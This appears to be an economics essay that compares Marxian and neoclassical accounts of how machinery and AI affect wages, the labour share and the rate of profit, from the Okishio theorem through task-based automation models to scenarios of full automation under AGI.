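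The loom that embodies 40 hours shows how this works. Suppose people with no machines make the looms one period before the weaving, and workers buy only cloth. Let *r* be the rate of profit per period. If a batch of cloth costs as much as *p* hours' wages, then

*p* = 40(1 + *r*)² + 100(1 + *r*)

The loom-makers' 40 hours earn profit for two periods and the weavers' 100 hours for one. Under hand weaving, an hour's wage bought 1/400 of a batch. If it still buys that much, *p* is 400 and the rate of profit rises to 115%.

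| Real wage after the loom spreads | Rate of exploitation | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 186% | 115% |
| Up 11% | 157% | 100% |
| Up 43% | 100% | 68% |

The last row is Marx's case of a constant rate of exploitation. (The rate is 68% instead of the earlier 56% because competition now gives weavers' and loom-makers' employers the same rate of profit.) Marx and Okishio therefore disagree mainly about who gains from machinery. The loom makes production cheaper, and the rate of profit falls only if workers receive enough of the gain. *Marx after Okishio* (2022) extends this result to many industries and gives conditions under which cost-cutting methods lower the rate of profit while the rate of exploitation stays constant. Marx's law can then hold arithmetically, but workers become much better off as the rate of profit falls, and Marx did not expect this to happen as capitalism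 approached its end.

Anwar Shaikh instead objected to Okishio's account of how owners choose methods. Suppose an owner with £100 of equipment makes 100 articles at 80p each and sells them for £1. His profit is £20, a 20% return on his equipment. With £200 of equipment he could make them for 70p each, raising his profit to £30 but lowering his return to 15%. In Okishio's account he would reject the new equipment, but Shaikh argued that he would buy it because he could then charge 75p, a price at which his rivals lose money. Li, Gu and Liang, in *The Empirical Relevance of the Okishio Theorem*, note that other economists have extended the theorem to cover fixed capital (equipment that lasts for many rounds of production), but those extensions don't settle what owners aim for. Nakatani and Hagiwara add that the result can also fail if owners judge new methods at prices that are not yet in equilibrium.

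Kliman objects that owners buy inputs before they sell output, and prices measured in labour time keep falling as productivity rises. In his example, output would be worth 25% more than the inputs if prices stayed the same, but prices fall by 8% each period. An owner who spends 100 therefore gets back 115, a 15% rate of profit. The rate has fallen from 22%, although real wages never changed. If innovation stopped, prices would settle and the rate would rise to Okishio's figure of 25%.

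The calculation is correct, but with his 115 the owner can buy 25% more goods than he started with. Whether profit has fallen depends on whether we measure it in labour time or goods, and someone who doubts that labour time governs value has little reason to choose labour time. Li and colleagues also cite work in which the theorem still holds when firms record capital at its original cost.

### Profit rates since the nineteenth century

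Li and colleagues tested Okishio's theorem on American non-financial companies from 1947 to 2018. Holding real wages constant statistically, they found that more capital per unit of labour raised the rate of profit in the long run, as Okishio predicted. But real wages rose to as much as 2.6 times their 1947 level, so the result doesn't show whether mechanisation and higher wages together lowered the rate.

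Most direct estimates of the world profit rate show a fall. Basu, Huato and colleagues (2022), in *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019*, found a steep decline until 1980 and a slower one afterwards. The economist Michael Roberts puts the average decline at about 0.5% a year, which would reduce a rate of 20% to about 15% over the period. Output per unit of capital fell faster, by 0.8% a year, so owners must have made up part of the loss by taking a larger share of output. Rotta and Kumar (2023), in *Was Marx Right?*, also found a falling world rate across 43 countries between 2000 and 2014. Esteban Maito found a downward trend with partial recoveries in 14 countries, using data going back to the nineteenth century.

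Results for single countries are less uniform. *La ley del descenso tendencial de la tasa de ganancia* (2025) reports a falling rate of profit in Spain from 1960 to 2024. Organic composition rose, but the rate of exploitation also fell slightly, and that fall alone would have lowered profits. In the United States, *Profit Puzzles* (2022) finds that the ratio of profit to capital was roughly flat for 40 years in the economy as a whole, although it fell among publicly listed companies. *70 Years of US Corporate Profits* (Barkai and Benzell, 2018) finds that profits after paying for the use of capital fell as a share of output until the early 1980s and then rose. Because this share is measured against output rather than capital, it could rise while Marx's rate of profit fell.

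The world estimates are good evidence of a long decline, but weaker evidence for Marx's explanation of it. Neoclassical theory, which does not rely on the labour theory of value, also predicts a lower return when capital grows faster than the workforce and technology stays the same, as when the 100-worker economy doubled its machines.

### AI as constant capital

In Marx's theory, AI is like any other machine if people still do much of the work. Suppose a firm that handles insurance claims spends 100 on offices and software and 100 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 100. An AI system that costs 40 takes over half of their work. The first firm to buy it cuts its costs from 200 to 190, and its rate of profit rises from 50% to 58%. Once its rivals have the same system, constant capital is 140 and wages are 50. If the rate of exploitation stays at 100%, the rate of profit falls to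 26%. To bring it back to 50%, wages would have to fall from 50 to 20 of the 100 in value that the remaining workers add. Cheaper food, housing and services could make that possible without lowering anyone's standard of living.

Marx's adoption test also implies that AI will spread unevenly. A translation system that costs $60 a day would replace a translator who earns $150 but not one who earns $40, even if it saved the same amount of labour in both places. Liu cites Aaron Benanav for a version of this argument, in which automation lowers displaced workers' wages so far that employers have less reason to buy expensive robots. Automation would then slow down, and people would more often end up in bad jobs than unemployed. The argument depends on machines staying expensive, because a translation system that cost $10 a day would also replace the translator who earns $40.

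Companies that make AI seem to have a very high organic composition. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, cites estimates that training the language model GPT-3 took several million dollars of computing and GPT-4 about $50–100 million, and notes that labour costs are small compared with spending on chips, energy and buildings. Timcke classes a trained model as fixed capital and says that serving another user costs almost nothing, which is an exaggeration because every answer uses electricity and chip time.

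The value of a model is harder to determine than the value of a loom. Copying a model takes almost no labour, and a rival may be able to train an equally good one for much less a year later. If a model is worth only the labour needed to reproduce it now, much of the training cost may never reappear in the value of what the model helps to make. If the owner still recovers that cost because others aren't allowed to copy the model, a Marxist would say that the money comes from surplus value produced elsewhere. Capital-intensive industries also receive surplus value from others when competition equalises profit rates. Because of these transfers, an AI company with few employees and large profits doesn't refute Marx, but the theory also makes no clear prediction about any one company's profits.

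Timcke interprets the AI boom as investors' response to low profitability elsewhere, and doubts that the returns will cover the investment. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025. But Timcke also reports that annual recurring revenue at the AI company Anthropic had reached $47 billion by mid-2026, which shows that customers will pay a great deal for AI. Revenue isn't profit, so Timcke could still be right about the returns. If so, investors will have paid too much, which can happen whether or not labour is the source of value.

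### The people behind the machine

AI also depends on human labour that its users don't see. People build chips and data centres, and others label images, write sample answers and rate a model's output. Liu notes that OpenAI relied on low-paid trainers in developing countries. For Marx, a chip can only pass on its value, because the labour of building it is already finished when an AI company buys it. Annotators who work for a profit-making contractor do living labour, and he would count them as exploited in the same way as weavers. But if models improve and need fewer annotators for each task they perform, this source of surplus value shrinks as well.

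Marx's theory applies less clearly to people whose writing and pictures became training data. Liu cites Christian Fuchs for the view that users of digital media also produce surplus value, although nobody pays them. On that view, AI could reduce paid work while the unpaid workforce grew. But these users don't sell their labour power, so they receive no wages. Marx's rate of exploitation is surplus value divided by wages, so it has no finite value in their case. People who object to companies using their work without payment can argue more simply from consent or ownership.

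The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli focuses more on why automation takes the form it does. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) traces computing to the division of mental labour. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of logarithm tables into simple steps for many people, and the English inventor Charles Babbage then designed a machine to perform them. Babbage also saw that dividing a job makes it cheaper. If a ten-hour job needs a £30-an-hour specialist for only two hours, and a £10-an-hour worker can do the rest, splitting it cuts the wage bill from £300 to £140. The American writer Harry Braverman used this principle in the 1970s to explain deskilling, in which managers take over planning and leave workers with simple tasks.

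AI could deskill a profession in this way if it drafted contracts and left people only to check them for missing clauses. Marx would expect pay to fall, because labour power that takes less training to produce has a lower value. But AI could also take over the routine tasks and leave the specialist's two hours of work, and the remaining job would then need more skill than before. Pasquinelli's account explains why employers look for tasks they can separate, but not which of those tasks AI will perform best.

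Pasquinelli also discusses theories in which workers' resistance drives automation. Marx cited the inventor James Nasmyth, who introduced self-acting tools after the engineers' strikes of 1851, cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 and increased his profits. An employer might pay more for AI than he saves in wages to protect himself from strikes, so the simple adoption test can underestimate how much firms will automate.

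In Project Syndicate's *Marx and the Mechanical Turk*, the economist Brad DeLong reports three criticisms of Marx by another economist, Suresh Naidu. According to Naidu, Marx thought more investment made workers less valuable to employers and so weakened their bargaining power, couldn't fully grasp how living standards could rise along with exploitation, and was fixated on the labour theory of value. The criticism about living standards is unfair to the theory, since Marx worked through an example in shillings where both rise, but it does apply to his gloomier forecasts.

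DeLong agrees that Marx was wrong, in his own time and for more than a century afterwards, to treat capital as a substitute for labour, but thinks Marx may not be wrong today. Marx's history of the cotton trade describes machines both raising demand for labour and replacing it. Spinning machines made yarn so cheap and plentiful that hand-loom weavers could work full time, and their earnings rose. This drew more people into the trade, and the number of weavers reached 800,000 before the power loom replaced them.

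## Automation in neoclassical wage theory

Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model can explain why cotton weavers prospered after one machine was introduced and lost their trade to another. In the model, wages depend on which tasks machines can do as well as on how many machines there are. A theory in which capital always helps workers, or always replaces them, can explain only one of these outcomes.

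### Tasks that pass to machines

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of the model in which every task is essential and firms spend the same amount on each. Machines can do a fraction *I* of the tasks, and firms use them for all of these because they are cheaper than workers at those tasks. Machine owners therefore receive the fraction *I* of income, and the labour share is 1 − *I*. The 100-worker economy fits this version if machines can do half of the tasks and a machine does as much work in a day as a worker.

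Suppose engineers find a way to automate another 1% of all tasks. The labour share drops from 50% to 49%, so if output stayed the same, the wage would fall by 2%. This is the displacement effect. But those tasks now cost less, so output grows, which is the productivity effect. In this version of the model output grows by about ln(*c*) per cent, where *c* is the cost of doing the task with a worker divided by the cost of doing it with a machine. With a fixed number of machines, the wage therefore rises only if

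ln(*c*) > 1/(1 − *I*)

When *I* is one half, the right-hand side is 2, so a worker must cost at least 7.4 times as much as the machine that replaces her. If the machine is only 20% cheaper than the worker, the productivity effect raises the wage by about 0.2% while displacement lowers it by 2%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation because it displaces as many workers as a much more productive technology would but adds little to output.

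New tasks that only people can do have the opposite effect on the labour share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. If an insurer automates its claims and then hires people to investigate the system's doubtful decisions, *I* falls again. Marx looked for new work of this sort in the 1861 census and found little. The model doesn't predict how much new work will appear, and Bastani and colleagues treat their changes in *I* as net of any new tasks.

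### The same invention in two economies

In the running example, *I* is the exponent on machines. Let automation raise it from 0.5 to 0.6, so that output becomes

*Y* = 10 × *K*^0.6 × *L*^0.4

(In the exact task model, the multiplier would also fall from 10 to 9.8, which makes little difference.) The table compares an economy of 100 workers and 400 machines with one that has 1,600 machines.

| Machines | Exponent on machines | Output | Wage | Rental of a machine | Labour share | Profit per unit of wages |
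|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 2,297 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 20.0 | 1.3 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1,600 | 0.6 | 5,278 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 40% | 1.5 |

Workers' share of output shrinks by a fifth in both economies, so output has to grow by a quarter to keep the wage unchanged. Output grows by 15% with 400 machines, so the wage falls, and by 32% with 1,600, so the wage rises. The wage breaks even at about 9.3 machines per worker. When machines are that plentiful, they rent for very little compared with a worker, so automating another task saves a lot.

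With only 100 machines, the same change would cut the wage from 5 to 4 and raise the rental to 6. No owner would automate at those prices, because a machine would cost more than a worker and do no more in any task.

All of this assumes that nobody can add machines. Bastani and colleagues assume instead that firms in a small open economy can rent as many as they like at a world price. Since the rental can't rise, competition passes the whole cost saving on to workers, so any automation that saves money raises the wage. If the rental stays at 2.5 in the economy with 400 machines, owners bring in machines until they have about 892, and the wage rises from 10 to 14.9 instead of falling to 9.2. With 892 machines, the wage would also have been about 14.9 under the old technique, but nobody would have installed that many, because the last one would have earned only about 1.7, less than the 2.5 rental.

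The same assumption determines whether wages rise in the paper's calibration to the European Union. Machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and automating a task initially cuts its cost by a fifth. Output grows by 12% and wages rise, but wages fall if the capital stock is fixed.

### Relative surplus value in the same figures

Profit per unit of wages, here equal to Marx's rate of exploitation, rises from 100% to 150% in both economies. A worker who used to produce the value of her wage in four hours of an eight-hour day now does so in 3.2. Marx would call this relative surplus value, because it comes from cheaper goods rather than a longer working day. In the economy with 1,600 machines, workers are also 6% better off, and Marx himself had worked through the case in which exploitation and workers' living standards rise together.

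The two theories differ over what determines the wage. In the simplest version of Marx's theory, workers still receive their customary 10 units in the economy with 400 machines and 20 in the one with 1,600. Owners keep the whole gain, so the rate of exploitation becomes 130% with 400 machines and 164% with 1,600. The neoclassical theory therefore predicts a lower wage than Marx's in the first economy and a higher one in the second. If the workers with 400 machines refused to accept less than 10 units, owners would hire only 87 of them. A Marxist would call the other 13 a reserve army. Both a Marxist and a neoclassical economist would expect competition from these 13 to lower the wage, but only the Marxist would call the new division of output exploitation.

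### Can the labour share be too high?

David Autor and B. N. Kausik generalise the example in *Resolving the automation paradox*. Under competition and constant returns, the wage is

*w* = λ × *Y*/*L*

where λ is the labour share. A larger λ gives workers a bigger part of output per worker, but it may go with a technique that produces less. Output per worker depends only on λ and on *k*, the amount of capital per worker, so the labour share that makes the wage as high as possible depends only on *k*. At that point, the gain from a slightly larger share exactly offsets the loss of output. The theorem adds a condition under which there is only one such point. If every share at which the two effects balance is a peak, there can't be two of them, since there would have to be a trough in between.

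In the running example, the labour share that maximises the wage is 1/ln(*k*), where *k* is the number of machines per worker. This is 72% with four machines per worker and 36% with sixteen, so the initial share of 50% is too low for workers in the first economy and too high in the second. New human tasks therefore don't always raise wages either. If they returned the labour share to 50% in the second economy, which has 1,600 machines, the wage would fall from 21.1 to 20, unless they also made labour more productive.

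Autor and Kausik then ask which case applies to twelve industrial countries. They fit a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution to American data for 1954–2019, and to pooled data for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. The estimated elasticity is 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries. They find that labour shares are above the wage-maximising level in all twelve countries, by the most in Denmark and the least in Italy. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (say from 60% to 59.4%) goes with a 2.4% rise in wages. The American share fell by about 0.1% a year, and they calculate that this accounted for 15.7% of real wage growth over the period. Technical progress and capital deepening accounted for most of the rest. In the other countries the share rose slightly, and they estimate that this reduced wage growth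 by about 6%.

These estimates depend on the unit used to measure capital. If we count the 1,600 machines in the running example as 800 pairs, the original production function becomes 14.1 × √(*KL*), which still gives an output of 4,000 and a wage of 20. If we then raise the exponent on capital to 0.6 and keep the multiplier at 14.1, the wage falls to 19.7, whereas it rose to 21.1 when we counted machines individually.

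Keeping the multiplier at 10 means assuming that one worker with one machine produces as much under the new technique as under the old. Keeping it at 14.1 means assuming the same for one worker with two machines. The labour share that maximises the wage depends on which of these assumptions about technology is made. In the example there was a reason to count machines singly rather than in pairs, because a machine and a worker get the same amount done in any task.

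The choice to count American capital in dollars is arbitrary, but it affects the result. The paper's formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which the estimate of 2.4 implies is very roughly $200. Measured in thousands of dollars, that is 0.2, and its logarithm is negative. In the simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, the formula then implies that a 1% fall in the labour share *lowers* the wage by about 2%. This is no better as an estimate, because refitting the equation in the new unit would also change the estimated elasticity. Autor and Kausik convert yen into euros to make countries comparable. If they had left Japanese capital in yen, the logarithm would have been almost 5 higher and Japanese workers' apparent gain from automation much larger.

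The theorem still holds, since anyone who correctly converts a whole family of production functions from one unit to another will find the same best labour share. But the finding that labour shares are too high and the 16% figure both require a reason for choosing the unit. The cost ratio *c* in the task model doesn't depend on that choice, because counting computers differently doesn't change what it costs to process a claim with a clerk or with software. Data on the cost of particular tasks would therefore be better evidence.

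Autor and Kausik also limit their result to competitive economies in which innovation or capital accumulation changes the labour share. If market power or weak competition policy reduces the labour share instead, they expect wages to fall with no offsetting gain. This happened in the monopsony example, where employers' power cut the wage from 5 to 4. The labour share fell from 50% to 40%, as it does here, but output stayed at 1,000.

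### Automating the better-paid jobs

Some workers are in the opposite position and earn more than they could elsewhere, because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer who pays extra to get better work. Economists call the difference a rent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds rents to the task model and shows that firms tend to automate the tasks where workers earn them.

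Suppose a worker earns 6.75 units a day, 35% more than she would earn in another job, where she would be paid the 5 units she adds to output. An AI system can do her current job for 6. Her employer saves 0.75 by switching, and she loses 1.75. The economy is 1 unit poorer, because it has used 6 units' worth of machinery to free a worker who adds 5 in her next job. In Marx's example of the loom, low wages stopped an owner from buying a machine that would have saved labour, but high wages can also lead an employer to buy a machine that uses more resources than it frees.

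They estimate that the American jobs automation eliminated between 1980 and 2016 paid an average premium of 35%. They support this with two kinds of evidence. Within detailed demographic groups, automation reduced wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect to find jobs with rents. The groups most exposed to automation also moved out of jobs that show other signs of paying a premium, such as low quit rates and large pay losses for laid-off workers.

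Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3% over those 36 years, and that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60–90% of the gain. This estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the wage premium in these jobs is a rent. If part of it rewards skills that the data don't record, less was wasted. The second is that wages in these jobs are rigid. In the example, any wage between 5 and 6 would leave both the worker and her employer better off than automation, so a union that expected the AI system might agree to a cut. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that fully efficient bargaining would prevent the waste, but many rents come from rules or pay scales that no single workplace can renegotiate.

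The rent model partly overlaps with Marx's account. When James Nasmyth brought in self-acting tools after the engineers' strikes, he was replacing workers whose organisation had made them expensive. In the rent model, an employer who only compares costs will first find it worth automating the jobs where workers have won the largest rents, even if he has no wish to break a union.

### Winners and losers among workers

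The average wage can rise while many people's pay falls. Suppose half of the workers in the economy with 1,600 machines are clerks and half are carers, neither group can do the other's job, and machines take over only clerks' tasks. Output rises from 4,000 to about 5,100. The carers' share of output stays at 25%, while the clerks' share falls from 25% to 15%. A carer's wage therefore rises from 20 to about 26, and a clerk's falls from 20 to about 15. If clerks can retrain as carers, their losses shrink and so do the carers' gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these knock-on changes ripple effects and estimate them for the whole American workforce.

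*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021), an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, explained how large changes in inequality could accompany modest productivity gains. According to Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021), they attributed 50–70% of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to falling relative wages among workers whose tasks firms had automated. Real wages for men without a high-school degree were 15% lower than in 1980. The later paper, which includes rents, attributes 52% of the growth in inequality between groups to automation, with 42 percentage points coming from lower demand for the displaced workers and 10 from lost rents.

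Automation made pay more equal within the exposed groups because it removed the best jobs open to people without much education. That fits the American record, in which inequality among workers without a college degree levelled off in the 1990s and then declined, while it kept growing among graduates. The period studied ends in 2016, so it covers robots and office software. A technology that drafts contracts or writes programs could displace different workers, and graduates may turn out to be the ones earning rents.

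### Two thresholds for AI

The running example has one kind of machine. AI needs buildings, power lines and vehicles around it, as workers do, and this creates a second way for wages to rise or fall. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, output is

*Y* = *K*^α × *N*^(1−α)

where *K* is now ordinary capital and *N* is a combination of labour and AI, with an elasticity of substitution σ between the two. If every worker earns her marginal product,

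wage = (1 − α) × *K*^α × *N*^(1/σ − α) × *L*^(−1/σ)

labour share = (1 − α) × (*L*/*N*)^(1 − 1/σ)

More AI raises *N*, and the formulas explain the two earlier thresholds. The labour share falls if σ is above 1, but the wage falls only if 1/σ is less than α, which means a σ above about 3 when α is 0.33. The 1/σ term in the exponent is there because human labour becomes the scarce part of *N* as AI accumulates, which raises the wage, especially when people and AI are poor substitutes. The α term reflects the fall in buildings and vehicles per unit of *N*, which lowers the wage. If σ is 2, a 10% rise in *N* increases the wage by 1.6%, and if σ is 5 it reduces the wage by 1.2%.

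The paper uses a σ of 2 and treats a fall in wages as unlikely, because published estimates lie mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 and the highest it cites is about 1.3. But those estimates measure how easily firms replaced labour with capital in general, much of it buildings and machines that couldn't do a person's job. They give little guidance on the σ of a system that can, which might be far above 3. Even then, workers could gain if ordinary capital grew fast enough, since the wage also depends on *K*.

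### Data centres and everything else

In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Paul Krugman (2026) argues that AI is slowing the growth of ordinary capital in the United States. He says spending on data centres has pushed up interest rates, and higher rates have reduced the building of houses, offices and factories. The higher rates have little effect on data-centre companies, because borrowing costs matter much less for chips that will be obsolete in a few years than for buildings that last for decades. Data centres also compete with other industries for electricity and memory chips. Economists usually blame government deficits for this kind of crowding out, but any large borrower can cause it when the economy is near full employment.

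Data centres affect workers because they employ few people for the money invested in them. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites an estimate that a typical 200-megawatt AI training campus costs $8.2 billion, and once running it needs perhaps 50 to 150 staff. Fixed assets per American worker average about $700,000, so the same money invested elsewhere would equip more than 10,000 people. He presents this as a modern version of Ricardo's argument about machinery. It also resembles Marx's example of a carpet factory whose owner bought machines with money that used to pay wages.

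The comparison counts the jobs that a given amount of capital supports, not the jobs lost. Near full employment, most of the 10,000 would find other work, but with less equipment per person. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, therefore expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. In the example economy with 400 machines and the original technique, suppose owners give up 40 machines and put the money into a data centre that employs nobody. All 100 people still have jobs, but the wage falls from 10 to about 9.5 before AI has taken over any tasks. Whether workers eventually recover the loss depends on how much the data centre's output benefits them. Krugman doubts that investors can be trusted to have judged this correctly, since tax breaks subsidise the boom and Meta spent $80 billion on its "metaverse" before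 largely abandoning it.

Economists disagree about how much AI investment has crowded out other investment. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports findings by Goldman Sachs economists, who put AI investment at about $600 billion for 2026, or 2% of GDP. They estimated in August that it had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced their investment by perhaps $10 billion. That figure leaves out two other effects they describe. Construction firms have moved crews and equipment to data centres, where their margins are more than twice as high as on non-tech projects, and companies that pay for AI have less to spend on other technology. Krugman's evidence, from October, is that investment outside technology has fallen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023 while technology investment has risen. The timing fits his explanation,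 but anything else that raised interest rates would also have reduced building, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall AI caused.

Investment outside technology rose during the 1990s boom because large inflows of foreign money paid for much of the new equipment. Krugman finds no sign of such inflows this time. The 1990s were closer to the task model's case in which firms can rent all the machines they want at a given price and automation raises wages. The situation in 2026 is closer to the case in which the stock of machines is fixed and so-so automation lowers wages.

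## What each theory predicts if machines can do almost all work

The task model can also describe an economy in which machines can do every task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough compute, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the economy's stock of compute grows without limit.

### Wages when compute can do any job

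Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand as the economy grows, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, literature and possibly academic economics as examples.

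Suppose output in the economy of 100 workers depends on two kinds of bottleneck work:

output = 10 × √(farm work × care work)

A person can do either. One unit of compute does as much farm work as a person, but replacing a carer takes four units.

| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Rental of a unit of compute | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5.0 | – | 100% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
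| 400 | 2,000 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 11,000 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 101,000 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 1% |

Without compute, half the people farm and half are carers. The first 100 units take over the farm work and everybody moves to care, which gives the same output and wage as the original economy with 100 machines. More compute then makes farm work plentiful and carers relatively scarce, so the wage rises. When it reaches 10, a carer costs as much as the four units of compute that could replace her. From then on firms use compute for care as well, and

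output = 2.5 × (compute + 400)

The 400 is the amount of compute that could replace all 100 workers. People and compute no longer make each other more productive, so output is just the sum of what each contributes. One more worker adds 10 units of output whether the economy has 400 units of compute or 40,000, so the wage stops rising while output keeps growing, and the labour share tends to zero.

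Restrepo argues that care work would eventually be automated too, although Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to suggest that people could keep it for themselves and leave the rest to AI. Under that division, farm work would keep expanding while the amount of care stayed fixed, so carers' wages would rise until it paid to automate care. People may keep doing supplementary work, but the cost of compute limits their wages. If a convincing artificial singer needs six units of compute, which cost 15 a day, a human singer who earns 12 keeps her job but can never earn more than 15.

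The labour share could take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023. That equals at most 100,000 brains, though an efficient AI might need much less compute than a brain to do the same work. He notes that capacity could reach 10^54 operations a second in the very long run, and all human brains together would be a negligible fraction of that.

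### Whether workers end up worse off

In the table, compute doubles the wage from 5 to 10. Restrepo proves that total wages in an AGI economy can't be lower than in an economy with no compute. A small, representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what such workers produced before AI existed. If that were more than their present wages, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their present wages must be at least as high as what they would produce in that zone.

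This proof doesn't show that wages will stay above their present level, though, because today's economy already has computers. Suppose there are 4,000 units of compute but AI can't yet do care work. Everybody works as a carer, output is about 6,300 and the wage is about 32. When AI learns to do care work, output jumps to 11,000 and the wage drops to 10. Workers still earn twice what they would with no compute, but less than a third of what they earned just before the change. Restrepo expects sudden falls like this if progress in AI methods sets the pace of automation. If the supply of compute sets the pace, as in the table, total wages rise smoothly.

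Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) comment on Restrepo's chapter in *Discussion*. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They also question the assumption that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, since others, such as rare earth minerals, could limit growth. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other inputs are scarce, because people in the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and materials. But he thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

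Thompson and colleagues point out that some work, such as professional sport, is valuable only because people do it. They don't think this would stop growth, because growth needs AI to do enough kinds of work, not all of them. They think cost is more likely to be an obstacle. One study they cite estimated that, for tasks computer-vision systems could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

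*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a similar end state with a model that ranks tasks by the compute they require. Automation starts with the simplest tasks and pushes wages down once it has gone far enough, while saving adds capital and pushes them up. Wages can collapse before the last task is automated. With ten times as much capital as labour, the wage falls to the return on capital once machines can do 91% of tasks. In one simulation of this case, wages grow until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

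In that "collapse", wages fall from a peak, as the carers' wages did. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation, so the fall is consistent with Restrepo's proof. But scarce minerals could make the outcome worse, with wages collapsing and output stagnating.

Korinek and Suh also consider a future in which there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be. Some work then always remains for people, and wages can rise forever. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), output in this scenario grows by about 2% a year. In the scenarios that reach full automation within five or 20 years, growth can be ten times faster, but wages collapse. Society could prevent the collapse by reserving enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people.

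### A profit rate of zero

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, models the same transition on Marx's assumptions. Let *L* be the number of jobs, α the fraction that AI has taken over, φ the value one worker adds and *w* her wage. Then

surplus value = (φ − *w*)(1 − α)*L*

Each job that AI takes over requires constant capital of *m*, on top of existing constant capital *c*₀. So

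rate of profit = (φ − *w*)(1 − α)*L* / [*c*₀ + *m*α*L* + *w*(1 − α)*L*]

As the share of jobs done by AI (α) approaches 1, surplus value disappears but constant capital remains, so the rate of profit falls toward zero. In Song's numerical example, a worker adds 2.2 units of value and is paid 1. The rate of profit starts at 86%, falls to 25% when AI has taken over 88% of jobs, and is below 5% at 99%. Cutting wages would not help much, because the rate of profit at 99% would be under 9% even if the remaining workers were paid nothing.

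New kinds of work can postpone this, but they have to appear faster and faster. If AI already does 90% of jobs and takes over another 1% of all jobs in a year, people lose a tenth of the jobs they still have. The total number of jobs would have to grow by about 10% that year to keep human employment steady.

Song's model explicitly assumes that AGI creates no new value. It also assumes that existing equipment keeps its value, which is harder to defend. Marx measured a machine's value by the labour needed to reproduce it now, and if AI builds the machines too, that labour also falls towards zero. The rate of profit is then a ratio of two quantities that both approach zero, and such a ratio need not approach zero itself. Song's first assumption is therefore enough to show that surplus value disappears, but not that the rate of profit does.

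Milanovic accepts that a fully automated economy would have no surplus value, but expects a second sector to develop alongside the automated one. As AI makes most things abundant, people may spend more on nurses, good teachers, cooks and athletes. This work uses little constant capital and yields a lot of surplus value. Competition equalises profit rates, so AI owners would receive much of that surplus value.

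Suppose the AI sector has capital of 800 and no workers. The service sector spends 50 on constant capital and 150 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 150. Under Marx's method of calculating prices, the total capital of 1,000 earns a profit of 15%. AI owners get 120 of the surplus, although they employ no workers, and service owners keep 30. If AI capital grows to 2,800 and services don't grow, the profit rate falls to 5%. Milanovic's reply therefore works only as long as demand for human services keeps up with investment in AI. A reader commenting on his essay doubted that it would, because children who grow up with AI-made writing and music may not care whether a human made what they read and hear.

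### Selling the output without wages

Milanovic claims that full automation would destroy profit in neoclassical theory too, but for a different reason. If nobody earns wages, it is unclear who would buy the output. Owners could not sell what their machines made unless governments redistributed a great deal of income.

Another reader objected, citing a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. If workers spend all their wages, firms get back in sales what they paid in wages. Profit then equals what owners spend on consumption and investment. Suppose an automated economy can make 1,000 units and pays no wages. If its owners consume 400 and invest 600 in new machines, they buy the whole output and profit is 1,000. If they consume 400 but invest only 300, firms sell 700 units and profit is 700.

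Demand can therefore fall short, but zero wages don't imply zero profit. In Korinek and Suh's model, owners have good reason to keep investing after full automation. They no longer run short of workers to operate the machines, so the return on capital no longer falls as they accumulate more of it. Milanovic's conclusion would follow if owners already had everything they wanted and saw no point in building more machines. That is possible, and Thompson and colleagues list such satiation among the things Restrepo's model leaves out, but neoclassical theory does not imply it.

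### Goods and hours

Both theories predict that labour's share of income will fall towards zero. They differ most over profit. In Song's model profit goes to zero, while in Restrepo's the owners of compute get nearly all income. Some of this difference arises because the models measure profit in different units.

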